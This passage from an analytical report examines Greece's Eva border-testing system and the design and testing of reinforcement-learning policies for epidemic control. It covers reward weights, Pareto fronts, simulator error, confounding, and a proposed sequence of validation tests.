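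Bastani and colleagues also argue that public data had almost no value for predicting which countries' travellers were risky. Their models used cases, deaths and testing figures to separate countries above 0.5% prevalence from those below it, and did barely better than chance unless they could also learn a separate adjustment for each country. This is hard to reconcile with the table, in which the public-data rules found 28% to 47% more infections than random testing in the peak season. Public data were probably somewhat useful, though a weak guide. The models may have done poorly because they had to predict Eva's own estimates, which were noisy enough to make even a good predictor look poor.

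Eva's designers also carried out this evaluation. They published their code and a version of the data grouped by country, port and two-day period, so outsiders can check part of the work. The detailed records remain with the Greek government for privacy reasons, and the published results give infections only relative to Eva's total.

### Did it slow the epidemic?

Eva found 1.85 times as many infections as random testing would have, but most infected travellers still entered undetected. If infections were spread evenly across ports, randomly testing 17% of arrivals would catch about 17% of the infected and miss 83%. Eva would then have caught about 31% and missed 69%, reducing the number of infected travellers who entered undetected by only about a sixth. If local infections were doubling every week and all of them stemmed from these travellers, this reduction would have delayed the epidemic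 by about two days.

This estimate leaves out some of Eva's benefits. For example, officials used Eva's prevalence estimates to send mobile testing teams to areas where many high-risk travellers were staying. Nobody has measured how many infections this prevented.

Two other studies, both of which share authors with the Eva team, are more favorable to Greece's border measures as a whole. Kostaki, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Molecular Epidemiology of SARS-CoV-2 in Greece*, compared virus genomes from Greece with genomes from elsewhere to identify imported infections. The imported share was 41% in March 2020, 11.5% from April to June, when strict travel restrictions applied, and 8.8% from July to September, after the borders reopened. They conclude that screening and other measures prevented imported cases from spreading further.

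The imported share could fall even if more infected people arrived, because diagnosed cases in Greece rose from 1,873 in the second period to 15,869 in the third. If the shares held for all diagnosed cases, imported cases rose from about 215 to about 1,400, although more testing explains part of the increase. The study sequenced only 0.8% of cases in the third period, and most of its samples came from the Athens region. The third period also began five weeks before Eva did.

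Bogogiannidou, Koureas and colleagues (2023), in *Does tourism affect the long term course of COVID-19 pandemic*, looked for antibodies in blood samples from Crete, which received about two million travellers in the summer of 2020. By December, 2.6% of people in Crete had been infected, compared with 10.8% on the mainland. Bogogiannidou and colleagues suggest that border measures, outdoor activities, sunlight and limited contact between tourists and locals may each have helped. However, the figures were nearly the same in October, at 1.4% in Crete and 1.5% on the mainland, and the large difference appeared only after the tourist season, so tourism measures are unlikely to explain it. None of this evidence isolates Eva's effect. Greece returned to lockdown as Eva's deployment ended, but this does not prove that Eva failed, because a country can have a large domestic wave even with good border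 testing.

### Why Greece could check the results

The guarantee for Eva is statistical and comes from data on real travellers rather than simulated ones. This was possible because Eva made thousands of small decisions a day and the laboratories reported results within 48 hours. Eva also chose travellers at random within each type and port, so the team knew roughly how likely each person was to be tested. Each mistake did limited harm. An unnecessary test used a place in the laboratory and took up to two days of someone's holiday, while a missed infection let in one more infected person among many. If mistakes had done more harm, it would have been hard to justify using so many tests for exploration.

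Any government that wants a similar system should have to record each traveler's probability of being selected for testing before the results arrive, and keep testing some travelers at random in every group. It should also choose in advance which testing rules to compare the system with, including a simple one that learns from the same tests. None of this requires a simulator, and most of it costs very little.

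Eva allocated tests automatically, but Greek officials decided which countries to put on the "grey list", whose travellers had to show a negative PCR test before entering. Eva could only suggest countries for the list. The COVID-19 taskforce usually began to discuss a country when its estimated prevalence passed 0.5%, and the prime minister's office reviewed the decision. The designers considered calculating an ideal cut-off, but officials found it hard to say how many lost visitors they would accept to keep out one infection, and they wanted room to consider other factors.

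Grey-listing a country was a much bigger step than testing one more traveller. A week after Greece listed a country, arrivals from it were on average 39% lower than the team's model predicted they would have been without the listing. Greece grey-listed only ten countries that summer, and officials did not choose them at random, so the team could not use inverse propensity weighting to estimate the effect. Instead, they used prediction models to compare the actual decisions with the same decisions taken nine days later, the most common lag they found in public case data. They estimated that acting earlier kept out a number of infected travellers equal to 6.7% (± 1.2%) of those Eva caught in the peak season. The ± figure covers errors in the models' predictions, but not the possibility that officials without Eva would have acted after a different delay or listed different countries.

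## What the system is told to optimise

Greek officials could grey-list a country without specifying how many visitors they would accept losing, but a system that weighs lockdowns against deaths cannot be trained until someone puts a number on that trade-off.

Suppose a government has two plans for the coming year. Plan A leads to 1,000 deaths and 20 weeks of restrictions, and plan B leads to 3,000 deaths and 8 weeks. To compare them, a designer has to choose a weight w, the number of deaths that count as much as one week of restrictions. The computer then minimises

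deaths + w × weeks of restrictions

Suppose plan A leads to 1,000 deaths and 20 weeks of restrictions, and plan B leads to 3,000 deaths and 8 weeks. If the reward treats a week of restrictions as equivalent to w deaths, the total harm is 1,000 + 20w under plan A and 3,000 + 8w under plan B. Plan A is better at a weight of 100 (3,000 against 3,800), plan B is better at 200 (4,600 against 5,000), and the two are equal at about 167. Epidemiologists can improve the estimates of deaths and weeks, but they can't learn from data about the virus whether a week of restrictions is as bad as 100 deaths or 200. Whoever writes the reward makes that political judgement, perhaps without noticing.

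### Where the weights come from

Designers seldom measure the harm that restrictions do. Bolshov and Chumachenko's review includes 11 reward functions that account for such harm, and five of these simply penalise strictness. This is easy to program, but it penalises closing schools and closing bars equally if both belong to the same level of restriction. Other designers estimate economic losses, though Bolshov and Chumachenko find that these estimates are generally simplified and often not based on real economic data.

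The English example shows how much a learned policy can depend on invented penalties. Iannucci and colleagues count one penalty point a day for each occupied intensive-care bed. A day of full lockdown adds 800 points multiplied by the number of days the lockdown has lasted and by the weight on restrictions. The tenth day of a full lockdown therefore counts as much as 1,600 occupied beds at the lowest weight (0.2) and 6,400 at the highest (0.8). Unsurprisingly, their policies allowed fuller wards at the higher weights.

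The day count also restarts whenever the policy leaves lockdown, even for a single ten-day block. Before weighting, the penalty is 168,000 points for 20 days of continuous lockdown, but 88,000 for two ten-day lockdowns with ten unrestricted days between them. The formula therefore favours switching lockdowns on and off, though a restaurant owner might well find closing and reopening twice worse than a single 20-day closure.

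Iannucci and colleagues chose these values through simulations and discussions with epidemiological experts, who may not be the best people to judge the harm of lost income or schooling. They call the values illustrative and invite governments to change them. The paper also gives two versions of the penalty for overfull intensive care. The description of the reward sets it at 100,000 points a day above 6,000 beds, but the experiments use a million points above 5,000 beds. A health department that copied the wrong version would unknowingly adopt a different policy on hospital capacity.

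In *H2-MARL*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a system that sets daily limits on travel between townships in four Chinese cities. It weighs strain on hospitals against lost mobility, and recalculates the two weights as the epidemic develops. According to Bolshov and Chumachenko, the system kept mobility in Guangzhou at about 63% and reduced hospital strain by 25.9% compared with an existing learning method. They also think the changing weights make the system easier to explain, because officials can see which goal is driving the advice.

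But designers who use a formula to set the weights are still choosing them. The system uses the entropy weight method, which in its standard form gives more weight to whichever quantity varies more in the data. If hospitals are 95% full every day for two weeks while mobility goes up and down, the standard formula gives hospital strain no weight. Designers can adapt the method to avoid this, but they then have to judge how the weights should change.

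Adding a new kind of harm to the reward can change the advice from strict to lenient. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Driven Pandemic Simulator with Reinforcement Learning*, simulated 500 people for 50 days, with a learned policy choosing among six levels of restriction every five days. Bolshov and Chumachenko report that the policy favoured strict lockdown until infections fell to a safe level when the reward prioritised either health or the economy. When it prioritised a psychological factor, which lowers the reward as restrictions get stricter, the policy preferred minimal restrictions. The advice was also fairly lenient when the reward combined all three factors.

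The same measures served both health and the economy here, so looking only for a trade-off between those two would have missed their conflict with the psychological factor. That factor penalises restrictions by construction, so the result doesn't show that lenient measures are better for people's mental health overall. Most of the other reward functions in the review have no such term, so they effectively give this harm a weight of zero.

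### How far ahead to look

The time horizon can reverse a recommendation even when everyone agrees on the weights. For example, in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020) re-ran the Report 9 model using Imperial's released code. They simulated 800 days from 1 January 2020, with no vaccine. The main measures lasted 91 days and distancing for the over-70s lasted 30 days longer, with nothing reimposed afterwards.

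One comparison adds school closures to three other measures: isolating people with symptoms, quarantining their households and distancing for the over-70s. The figures below, from Rice and colleagues, are for measures that begin after 100 intensive-care cases.

| Outcome in the UK | Without closures | With closures |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths by the end of the first wave | 177,000 | 75,000 |
| Deaths over 800 days | 262,000 | 357,000 |
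| Peak intensive-care beds needed, first wave | 62,000 | 33,000 |
| Peak intensive-care beds needed, 800 days | 62,000 | 51,000 |

Closing schools saves 102,000 lives if deaths are counted only until the first wave ends in July 2020, but causes 95,000 additional deaths if the count continues until March 2022. The closures suppress the first wave, so fewer young people become immune. When schools reopen, infections rise again among the young, and many more people are infectious when distancing for the over-70s ends a month later.

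The choice of goal also matters. Over the full 800 days, school closures still lower peak demand for beds, so a reward based on hospital capacity favours them, while a reward based on deaths does not. Rice and colleagues conclude that nobody can optimise a strategy without first ranking cases, intensive-care demand and deaths. Report 9's own tables already contained the result on closures, but few people noticed it.

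This result is not good evidence that Britain should have kept its schools open. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to reanalysis of model used for Imperial Report 9*, Matthew Keeling objected that it depends on lifting every measure after three months and letting the second wave run uncontrolled. Mark Woolhouse called the scenario probably unrealistic, since the government was already reimposing measures, but he took from it a warning against short-term thinking. If a vaccine arrives before the second wave, it may also prevent deaths that the measures would otherwise only have postponed.

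Choosing a horizon therefore requires a guess about what will happen before it ends. A learned policy that can reimpose measures would avoid the worst of the second wave in this simulation. But if it optimises over only the next 100 days, as the policies of Iannucci and colleagues do, it will choose its first measures without taking that wave into account.

The conflict between goals also appears outside the three-month scenario. *Estimating the impact of school closures on the COVID-19 dynamics* modelled the epidemics of 74 countries from 2020 to 2022, both with their actual closures and with schools open throughout. In the median estimates, closures reduced peak pressure on hospitals in 72 countries, while their effect on COVID deaths ranged from a 73% reduction in Thailand to a 7% increase in the UK. The UK increase is small and comes from a model, but it is in the same direction as the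 re-run.

### Showing the options instead

Designers can avoid choosing a weight by presenting several plans and letting officials pick one. A plan is on the Pareto front if no other plan improves on it in one respect without being worse in another. Alongside plans A and B, officials might be offered plan C, with 2,200 deaths and 15 weeks of restrictions, and plan D, with 2,500 deaths and 16 weeks. Plan D is worse than C in both respects, so officials have no reason to choose it. Plans A, B and C form the front, and choosing among them requires weighing deaths against restrictions.

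The front can also include good compromises that a weighted sum would never select. Plan C does worse than A at every weight up to and including 167, and worse than B at every weight from 167 upwards. Yet a minister who thinks 3,000 deaths are too many and 20 weeks too long could reasonably choose C.

Colas and colleagues built EpidemiOptim partly for this purpose, and say they can't decide the right weight themselves. In their example, a policy decides each week whether to lock down the Paris region, and the tool plots deaths against lost economic output over a year. Users can move a slider for the weight, or set a maximum for deaths or lost output, and watch the policy change. At weights below 0.2 or above 0.8, the policy either always locks down or never does.

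But a slider can hide the judgement again, because the meaning of its middle position depends on how the designers scale deaths and economic costs. The paper gives scaling factors of 65,000 deaths and €1 billion. If those figures are correct, setting the slider to 0.5, which weights the two equally, values a death at about €15,000. Scaling by €150 billion instead, roughly the cost of a full year of lockdown, would raise that to €2.3 million at the same setting. The €1 billion may be a misprint, but officials could not tell by looking at the slider.

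Policies in the middle of the front can also be riskier than their averages suggest. Colas and colleagues found that policies averaging between 1,000 and 50,000 deaths usually did very well in some simulated epidemics and very badly in others. A policy with a 60% chance of 1,000 deaths and a 40% chance of 50,000 averages 20,600, which looks like a moderate compromise on the graph even though neither outcome is close to that average.

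*Exploring the Pareto front of multi-objective COVID-19 mitigation policies using reinforcement learning* (Reymond, Hayes and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to a model that had been used to advise the Belgian government. The study looked for ways out of the country's first lockdown between May and August 2020. Each week, the policy sets how much contact to allow at work, at school and in leisure time. The two goals are to minimise hospital admissions and the contacts that people miss.

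The study used a Pareto-conditioned network, a single neural network that covers the whole Pareto front between admissions and missed contacts. During training, the network learns from records of how many admissions and missed contacts followed each action. An official then picks a pair of totals as the target, and the network chooses actions each week to reach it. For the same number of missed contacts, some of these policies led to over 20,000 fewer admissions than keeping restrictions at one fixed level. The comparison did not include a threshold rule, so part of this gain may come simply from being able to respond to the epidemic.

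Some policies lifted restrictions early, so that admissions began to rise only at the end of August, when the simulation stopped. Others had similar totals but did not start a new wave. Two plans can therefore be at almost the same point on the front but leave the country in very different situations, so Reymond and colleagues want experts to interpret the policies carefully before anyone uses them.

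A front also leaves out any harm that is not on its axes. In the Belgian study, a missed lesson and a missed dinner with friends both count as missed contacts. The economic cost in EpidemiOptim is lost output within the year, so a child's lost schooling and a retired person's isolation add nothing to it. Even when the model counts a harm, the total does not show who suffers it. A loss of €10 billion looks the same on the graph whether it is spread across the Paris region's 12.3 million residents, at about €800 each, or falls on 500,000 restaurant and hotel workers, at €20,000 each.

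### If officials refuse to name a weight

Requiring officials to set a numerical weight for restrictions against deaths could lead them to reject the system, or to approve a number that the programmers suggest. A minister who announced that a week of restrictions was worth 150 deaths would face hostile headlines. Officials may also not know what weight they would accept, as in Greece, or may fear that a published figure will bind them after circumstances change. Iannucci and colleagues acknowledge that social losses and preferences are inherently hard to quantify.

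A government that chooses plan A over plan B is acting as if a week of restrictions were worth fewer than 167 deaths, even if it refuses to name a weight. A front makes the decision easier because officials can choose between concrete plans without stating a general value for a life. They don't need an exact weight to choose between A and B, because they only have to say whether a week is worth more or less than 167 deaths.

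Showing officials the whole Pareto front works well for two goals but less well for six. Reymond and colleagues note that the number of best policies can grow exponentially with the number of goals. No minister will study thousands of plans, so advisers would have to select a few, which would give them some of the power that the front was meant to take away from programmers. They should at least publish how they chose. If officials won't choose even among a handful of plans, the system should present the options without recommending one.

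### What to disclose

Every recommendation should come with its weights in units that people understand, such as deaths per week of restrictions, rather than as a slider position. If the system adjusts the weights automatically, officials need the formula and the values it produced that day.

The advice should also state the time horizon and what the designers expect to change before it ends, such as the arrival of a vaccine. The designers should repeat the analysis with a shorter and a longer horizon, and report how many people are infectious on the last day. These checks would have exposed the Belgian policies that lifted restrictions too early.

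Designers should list the harms they left out and say which way including each one would probably shift the advice. They should break down deaths, lost income and lost schooling by age, income and region. If the simulator has no income groups, as many don't, they should say they don't know how these harms are divided between rich and poor.

Finally, officials need to know the weights at which the recommendation changes. For a few fixed plans, this takes only the arithmetic above. For learned policies, it usually means retraining at several weights, although one method in EpidemiOptim trains a single policy that accepts any weight as an input. A notice to ministers might read: "We recommend plan A if you think a week of restrictions is worth fewer than 167 deaths, and plan B if you think it is worth more. We counted COVID deaths and weeks of restrictions for one year, and did not count lost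 schooling or postponed operations." If ministers disagree about whether a week is worth more or fewer than 167 deaths, they should receive both plans.

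## Testing a learned policy before it gives advice

The notice to ministers compares 1,000 deaths under plan A with 3,000 under plan B, and both figures come from a simulator. Relying on them means accepting that the code is correct, that the simulator reproduces past epidemics, and that the policy would work in a real one. Researchers often present evidence for one of these claims as if it supported the next.

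Code is the easiest to check because some answers are known in advance. For example, an SIR program with R set to 3 and no interventions must show about 30% of people infectious at the peak. In *EpiWorld*, Memon, Su and colleagues (2026) re-ran the simulator that had generated their training data and reproduced the stored epidemics exactly. This is good evidence that the program runs as it did before, but not that a real epidemic would follow the same course.

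### What matching a past epidemic proves

Bolshov and Chumachenko list how each of their 13 studies checked its simulator. The checks fall into five groups.

| Main check on the simulator | Studies |
|---|---|
| Predicted data left out of the fitting | 2 |
| Reproduced data from a past epidemic | 7 |
| Agreed with another model | 2 |
| Simulated population resembled census and travel surveys | 1 |
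| Behaved as expected without interventions, on invented data | 1 |

Most of the studies therefore support only the claim about past data. Four did not compare their simulated epidemics directly with a real one, and none tested its policy in a live epidemic.

Some of the matches are also very loose. Zong and Luo, like Kompella and colleagues, checked their simulator against a single number, the time deaths took to peak in Sweden. Zong and Luo then trained policies for California, Arizona, Nevada and Utah. The two studies that predicted unseen data did better. Wan and colleagues, for example, repeatedly left out part of their data from six Chinese cities and predicted it with an average error of 18%. Even this tests the simulator's forecasts only under the measures those cities used, and a learned policy is useful only if it sometimes recommends different ones.

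Two simulators can match the same epidemic curve perfectly and still support different decisions about what to do next. Suppose R was 3 before a lockdown and 0.8 during it. In simulator A, the lockdown caused the whole fall. In simulator B, frightened people halved R to 1.5 by staying at home, and the lockdown lowered it from there to 0.8. If the fear and the lockdown began in the same week, both simulators reproduce the past exactly. But if the government lifts the lockdown while people are still careful, infections grow about 270-fold in four weeks in simulator A and fourfold in simulator B, assuming the running example's recovery rate and few immune people.

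Eleven of the 13 studies also varied some of their assumptions, which helps, but most of them changed only parameter values, not the equations. Du and colleagues, for instance, tried values of R from 7.5 to 8.5. Wan and colleagues went further and repeated their analysis with an SEIR model instead of an SIR model.

### How a learner exploits a simulator's errors

Every simulator has errors. A hand-made plan is affected by these errors only by chance, but training searches for high-scoring actions, including those that score well only because of an error.

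A simulator may assume that lockdowns work faster than they do. Beregi and Parag point out that the usual formula for their type of model changes R the moment a measure starts, so they use a version in which the effect builds up gradually. Suppose a learner trains without this correction, and its reward penalises each day of lockdown and, far more heavily, each occupied bed above 5,000. The policy with the best score waits until the last day on which a lockdown can still hold the simulated peak at 5,000 beds. If real lockdowns take five days longer to work, infections keep growing at 0.2 per day for those five days, and the peak reaches about 13,600 beds. Locking down a week sooner would have looked wasteful in the simulator, but the real peak would have been about 3,400 beds.

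Running the policy on 1,000 new epidemics from the training simulator would make the designers more confident in the wrong number without exposing the error, because all 1,000 epidemics contain it.

The more policies a computer tries in a simulator, the more the best score tends to overstate how well that policy works. Suppose 1,000 policies are equally good, but the simulator's estimate of deaths under each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 100. The policy that looks best will, on average, appear to save about 320 more lives than it really does. If officials used the same simulator to pick the best of five hand-made plans, the overstatement would be about 120. This is a problem for learned policies because their main attraction is that they come from large searches.

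In *Optimal control prevents itself from eradicating stochastic disease epidemics*, Russell and Cunniffe (2025) show a related failure with a simulated plant disease. They computed the best schedule for removing trees in a smooth model, where 0.3 of a tree can be infected, and then applied it in a model with whole trees and random infections. The schedule removed too few trees to eradicate the disease reliably. Recomputing it during the outbreak helped, but not enough. When the budget was large enough for eradication, simple rules, such as removing every infected tree at one site before moving to the next, could do better.

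### Testing in other people's simulators

Developers should train a policy in one simulator, freeze it, and test it in several others built by different teams. Several are necessary because no single model works well throughout an outbreak (*Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting*, 2026). They should run the same tests on a well-tuned threshold rule, choosing its thresholds in the training simulator and then freezing them too. Retuning the rule for each new simulator would give it an unfair advantage over the learned policy.

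The threshold rule may well lose less performance than a learned policy when both are moved to a different simulator. *LLM-Based Hierarchical Coordinated Control with Continuation-Aware Policy Learning* (2026) compared methods for controlling traffic and electricity in a fast simulator and then in a more detailed one. A simple feedback rule lost 4.3% of its performance and a planning program lost 6.9%. Every trained or prompted method lost more, except the one the paper proposes. The paper's explanation is that a rule working from the current measurement "has little to overfit". Epidemics may differ, but a learned policy that beats a threshold rule by 5% in the simulator it was trained in could easily do worse than the rule in another.

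Among recent epidemic studies, EpiWorld comes closest to this kind of test. Its large language model recommends measures for each US state, and a neural network trained on epidemic data predicts the consequences. The system also keeps written lessons from its simulated epidemics and uses them in later decisions. Memon and colleagues recognised that a method might be exploiting quirks of the network, so they took six methods already scored in the network and reran them in an SEIR simulator.

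The ranking was the same in the network and the SEIR simulator. Compared with the historical measures, the full system reduced hospital admissions by 22.0% in the network and 25.5% in the simulator. Its strongest rival, a reinforcement learner called EpidRLearn, reduced them by 13.9% and 14.7%. This is useful evidence that the system was not merely exploiting the network.

The SEIR simulator generated the network's training data, so the two share assumptions about how the disease spreads, although Memon and colleagues call the simulator independent. This result is therefore not evidence that the simulator is right. The study's most striking figure, a 59% reduction in admissions during the US Omicron wave, was not tested this way, because it comes from a network trained on real data, for which there was no second simulator. Memon and colleagues also tried a fixed rule that responds in proportion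 to severity, which achieved about three fifths of the language model's reduction without the lessons. They did not compare the system with a tuned threshold rule.

In what may be their most informative result, Memon and colleagues found that applying lessons from Omicron to a simulated first wave, where nobody was immune, made outcomes 12.1% worse. Stricter measures had achieved little extra against Omicron, so the system responded too weakly to a disease that those measures could have slowed. Memon and colleagues now keep a separate set of lessons for each setting, which works only if somebody recognises a new setting in time.

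Beregi and Parag use stronger baselines but only one model. They compare a method that plans ahead with two simpler strategies: a lockdown threshold and a fixed cycle of 45 days of lockdown followed by 9 days without restrictions. The planner usually does best, but when reports arrive 10 to 14 days late on average, a fixed cycle can outperform it because the cycle doesn't use the data. In some runs with long delays, infections exceeded the target by a factor of 100. Beregi and Parag also report that the planner can adapt to surprises, such as a new variant or measures that work less well because people change their behaviour. But the planner's projections and the "true" epidemic come from the same kind of model, so these tests do not show how the planner would do in a simulator built on different equations.

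Iannucci and colleagues' test has the same gap, since they ran both their tuned threshold rule and their Q-learner in one fitted model. *Neetyabhas* (2026), which trains a policy to balance health and the economy, reports results from a single model of a small community. None of these studies tests both a frozen policy and a tuned threshold rule in several simulators built by other teams.

Testing a policy on several teams' models would take coordination more than new science. *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty* describes a process for urgent decisions, with a case study from early in the pandemic. Teams could test a learned policy in such an exercise if they agreed on a common format, so that every simulator supplied the same inputs, such as daily admissions, and accepted the same actions. The hardest part would be agreeing on what "level 3 restrictions"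 do in each model, and the policy needs to work despite that disagreement.

### A week too early or too late

Even in a perfect simulator, a policy can depend on timing that no government could achieve. The 28-day intervention that Morris and colleagues proved to be best for lowering an SIR peak first holds the number of infectious people level and then stops transmission completely. With R at 3 and an average infectious period of 14 days, solving their equations gives about 17 days of the first phase and 11 of the second. The same equations give these peaks:

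| Start of the 28-day intervention | Peak share of people infectious |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 30% |
| Best day | 14% |
| One week early | 22% |
| One week late | 24% |

Morris and colleagues describe the peak after a late start as barely lower than with no intervention. That slightly overstates the harm of delay for this version of the plan, but a week's delay still loses about 60% of the benefit.

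The plan deliberately lets many people catch the disease before the government intervenes, so that fewer remain susceptible afterwards. It is fragile because the best starting day falls while infections are growing fast. A government that starts late can't undo the infections that have already passed the intended peak, whereas one that starts early faces the worst in a second wave and has some time to correct the mistake.

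Simplifying the plan does not remove its fragility. Morris and colleagues found that cutting contacts by a constant amount for 28 days, with the best strictness and starting date, does nearly as well as the ideal plan but is also fragile. They suggest adding weak measures that last much longer, because a week's error does less harm when the epidemic grows more slowly. *Control of SIR Epidemics* (2024) notes that the optimal strategy for its own SIR problem is not robust to errors in the parameters or the infection count, and proposes always acting on the worst case within known error bounds. This is safer, but it leads to more isolation than necessary whenever conditions are better than the worst case, and it fails if the bounds are too narrow.

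A learned policy that responds to new data can correct some of its mistakes, unlike a fixed 28-day plan. But its advice can still come too late, because data arrive late and officials need time to act. Designers should have to report how the policy performs when every action takes effect a week later than it recommends. If hospitals overflow in that test, the policy needs a larger safety margin, even if its average score is good.

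### Why past epidemics cannot settle the question

Experimenting on a live epidemic would be unethical, so *Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic Intervention Policies with MORL* (2025) names two other ways to train a policy: use a simulator, or learn from the measures governments took in the past. Learning from past measures avoids the simulator's errors, and in principle the same records could also be used to judge a finished policy.

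The weighting method that worked for single tests at the Greek border runs into trouble with a series of decisions. For 20 weekly decisions, the weight on each historical record is

weight = (p₁/q₁) × (p₂/q₂) × … × (p₂₀/q₂₀)

where p is the probability that the learned policy would make the choice recorded in that week, and q is the probability that the government would.

Suppose every government had tossed a coin each week to decide whether to lock down, so that every q is ½. The chance of any particular sequence of 20 choices would then be 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. If the learned policy recommends one definite choice each week, a country that made the same 20 choices gets a weight of about a million, and every other country gets zero. With 216 countries, the chance of at least one match is about 1 in 4,900. The estimated average number of deaths under the policy is zero if no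 country matches, and about 4,900 times the matching country's deaths if one does.

If the test covered only three yes-or-no decisions, there would be eight possible sequences, and about 27 of the 216 countries would match each one. However, three decisions are too few to judge a policy that decides weekly. Analysts can also fill the gaps with a model's predictions, but then they are relying on a simulator again.

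Real governments did not toss coins, which makes matters worse. They locked down because hospitals were filling up, so the places with lockdowns were often the places with the worst outbreaks. Suppose, for example, that a lockdown halves deaths in each of 100 regions:

| Outbreak | Regions with a lockdown | Deaths in each | Regions without | Deaths in each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 40 | 100 | 10 | 200 |
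| Mild | 5 | 10 | 45 | 20 |
| All regions | 45 | 90 on average | 55 | 53 on average |

A learner trained only on the last row would estimate that lockdowns increase deaths. This error comes from confounding, which occurs when something that influenced the decision, here the severity of the outbreak, also influenced the result. If the data include severity, an analyst can compare regions within each row and get the right answer. But if a minister acted on a phone call from a hospital director, the reason for the decision is missing from the data, and adding more countries will not supply it.

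Kwak, Ling and Hui (2021), in *Deep reinforcement learning approaches for global public health strategies for COVID-19 pandemic*, trained a policy on records of this kind from 216 countries and territories between January and November 2020, divided into three-day steps. At each step, the policy chooses one of three levels of lockdown and one of three levels of travel restriction. The reward, which includes no penalty for restrictions, falls when infections or deaths accelerate and rises when recoveries do, with infections counting twice as much as either deaths or recoveries.

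The policy generally recommended acting earlier than governments had, with at least mild restrictions by the day of a country's first case. It also recommended stricter measures than governments used until April 2020. Kwak and colleagues suggest that such a system could support decisions in future pandemics.

These data are hard to interpret, as one of Kwak and colleagues' own results shows. Countries that acted early had fewer deaths per person when the researchers counted days from each country's first case, but not when they counted from 31 December 2019. If two countries both locked down on 20 March, but one had its first case on 25 January and the other on 15 March, counting from the first case makes the second country 50 days faster. It may have had fewer deaths simply because the virus arrived later, after doctors and the public had seen what was happening in Italy.

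The countries also differed in life expectancy and income. In the group with the highest death rates, median life expectancy was 79 years and median income per person was about $25,000, compared with 67 years and about $4,000 in the group with low but not zero death rates. Older populations are more vulnerable to COVID-19, and richer countries probably recorded a larger share of their deaths. The policy can partly adjust for these differences because its inputs include income and life expectancy, but they don't include how careful people already were.

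The reward may also have produced the main recommendation by itself. When the growth rate of cases did not change, a country earned a positive reward only if it had at least one case or at least one restriction in place. Before the first case, a country therefore scored higher with a restriction than without one, so a learner would probably recommend early restrictions even if they were useless.

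To check the policy, Kwak and colleagues compared its advice with the actual measures and found that the epidemic tended to accelerate when governments were less strict than it advised. But a policy that reacts to rising cases will advise stricter measures when the epidemic accelerates, so the acceleration could just as easily have caused the gap in strictness as resulted from it. The researchers also simulated the policy's benefits in a compartmental model, where simulator error is again a problem. They list poor case data and missing economic costs among their limitations, but not confounding. Acting early may well have been right, and Morris and colleagues give a good reason to prefer it, but we cannot tell from these records how much it helped.

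Narrower questions are easier to answer. *A framework for counterfactual analysis, strategy evaluation, and control of epidemics* (2024) uses data from two American universities, Illinois and Purdue, that tested people for COVID-19 and isolated those who were infected. It uses the reproduction number (R) on campus to estimate what R would have been with more or less isolation. This doesn't require a record of an outbreak with that level of isolation, but it does require a formula linking isolation to R. Such a formula is easier to defend for isolating people who test positive than for closing a country's restaurants.

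### Five tests, in order

No single test can support all three claims, so a learned policy should have to pass a sequence of them, starting with the cheapest.

| Test | Procedure | The policy passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | A second team runs the published code and tries it on problems with known answers | The results match, apart from random variation |
| Unseen simulators | Other teams run the frozen policy and a frozen threshold rule in at least three simulators of their own | It beats the rule in most of them and overfills hospitals no more often in any, even with actions a week late and reports two weeks late |
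| Past outbreaks | The system works through earlier waves week by week, using only data available at the time | Its forecasts under the actual measures beat a simple continuation of the recent trend in every wave |
| Shadow run | The system issues dated recommendations on live data, and nobody acts on them | Its forecasts still beat the simple trend, its advice arrives on time, and outside experts find no dangerous recommendation |
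| Limited use | Officials follow the advice for small, reversible decisions in part of the country | Results are at least as good as in comparison areas, on a measure chosen beforehand |

The exact pass marks are open to argument, but the designers should fix them before testing begins. They should also report deaths, admissions and days of restrictions for every test. Total reward is of little use to a minister, and *Domain-driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* argues that it is also a poor way to compare epidemic learners.

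When a policy fails a test, its developers may be tempted to adjust it and try again. After a few rounds, they have in effect trained the policy on the "unseen" simulators, and it may have adapted to those simulators' errors too. An outside body should therefore reserve at least one simulator and one past outbreak for a final test.

The test should use only the data available at the time, which is difficult because health agencies revise their case counts for weeks. It therefore needs archived copies of the figures as they first appeared. Designers also have to remove knowledge gained later, such as the length of the incubation period or the coming arrival of a more transmissible variant. The test should include a wave with a new variant, since the Omicron lessons in EpiWorld failed when the setting changed.

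The past-outbreak test and the shadow run can both confirm forecasts, but not the benefits of different measures. *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (2026) explains that forecasts made under the policy actually in use can be compared directly with outcomes, without off-policy evaluation. The same applies here if the system forecasts what will happen under the government's own measures. If it recommends a lockdown and the government keeps everything open, evaluators can later check whether hospitals filled up as the system predicted, but not what the lockdown would have done.

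A shadow run can still expose problems that no simulator contains. A hospital may send its figures three days late, or a change in the definition of a COVID admission may make the system suddenly recommend reopening. Bolshov and Chumachenko call for such tests during live outbreaks, in collaboration with health agencies, because of data delays and shifts in behaviour. The run should cover at least one rise and one fall in infections, since a period of low, stable infections does not test difficult decisions. An independent body should store each recommendation on the day it appears, so that the designers cannot alter it later to make the system look better.

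There will not be time for all these tests once a new pandemic begins. Designers can complete the first three in advance for a range of imagined diseases, and they can rehearse the shadow run on influenza every winter. The rehearsal would show whether the data arrive, though it would not prove that the system can handle a new virus.

Limited use is the only test on the list that can measure the effect of following the advice. It works best when officials have no strong reason to prefer one option. Suppose 40 districts are ready to relax a minor restriction, and both the system and the officials consider this Monday and next Monday about equally good. A lottery could assign the dates. Every q would then be known, and each district would have one decision instead of 20, so the weighting method would work again. Infections crossing district borders would make the comparison less clear, and the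 result would apply only to relaxing a minor restriction a week earlier or later.

The first four tests should be mandatory before a learned policy advises any decision-maker, and the fifth before officials routinely rely on it for smaller decisions. A national lockdown cannot go through such a lottery, so advice to impose one should come with a statement that the policy's benefits have been tested only in simulators, along with the tuned threshold rule's recommendation for the same day.

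## Reporting how uncertain a recommendation is

Each recommendation needs its own statement of uncertainty, because a learned policy that has passed all five tests can still give bad advice on a given day. Without that statement, a minister advised to lock down can't tell whether the choice was obvious or nearly even.

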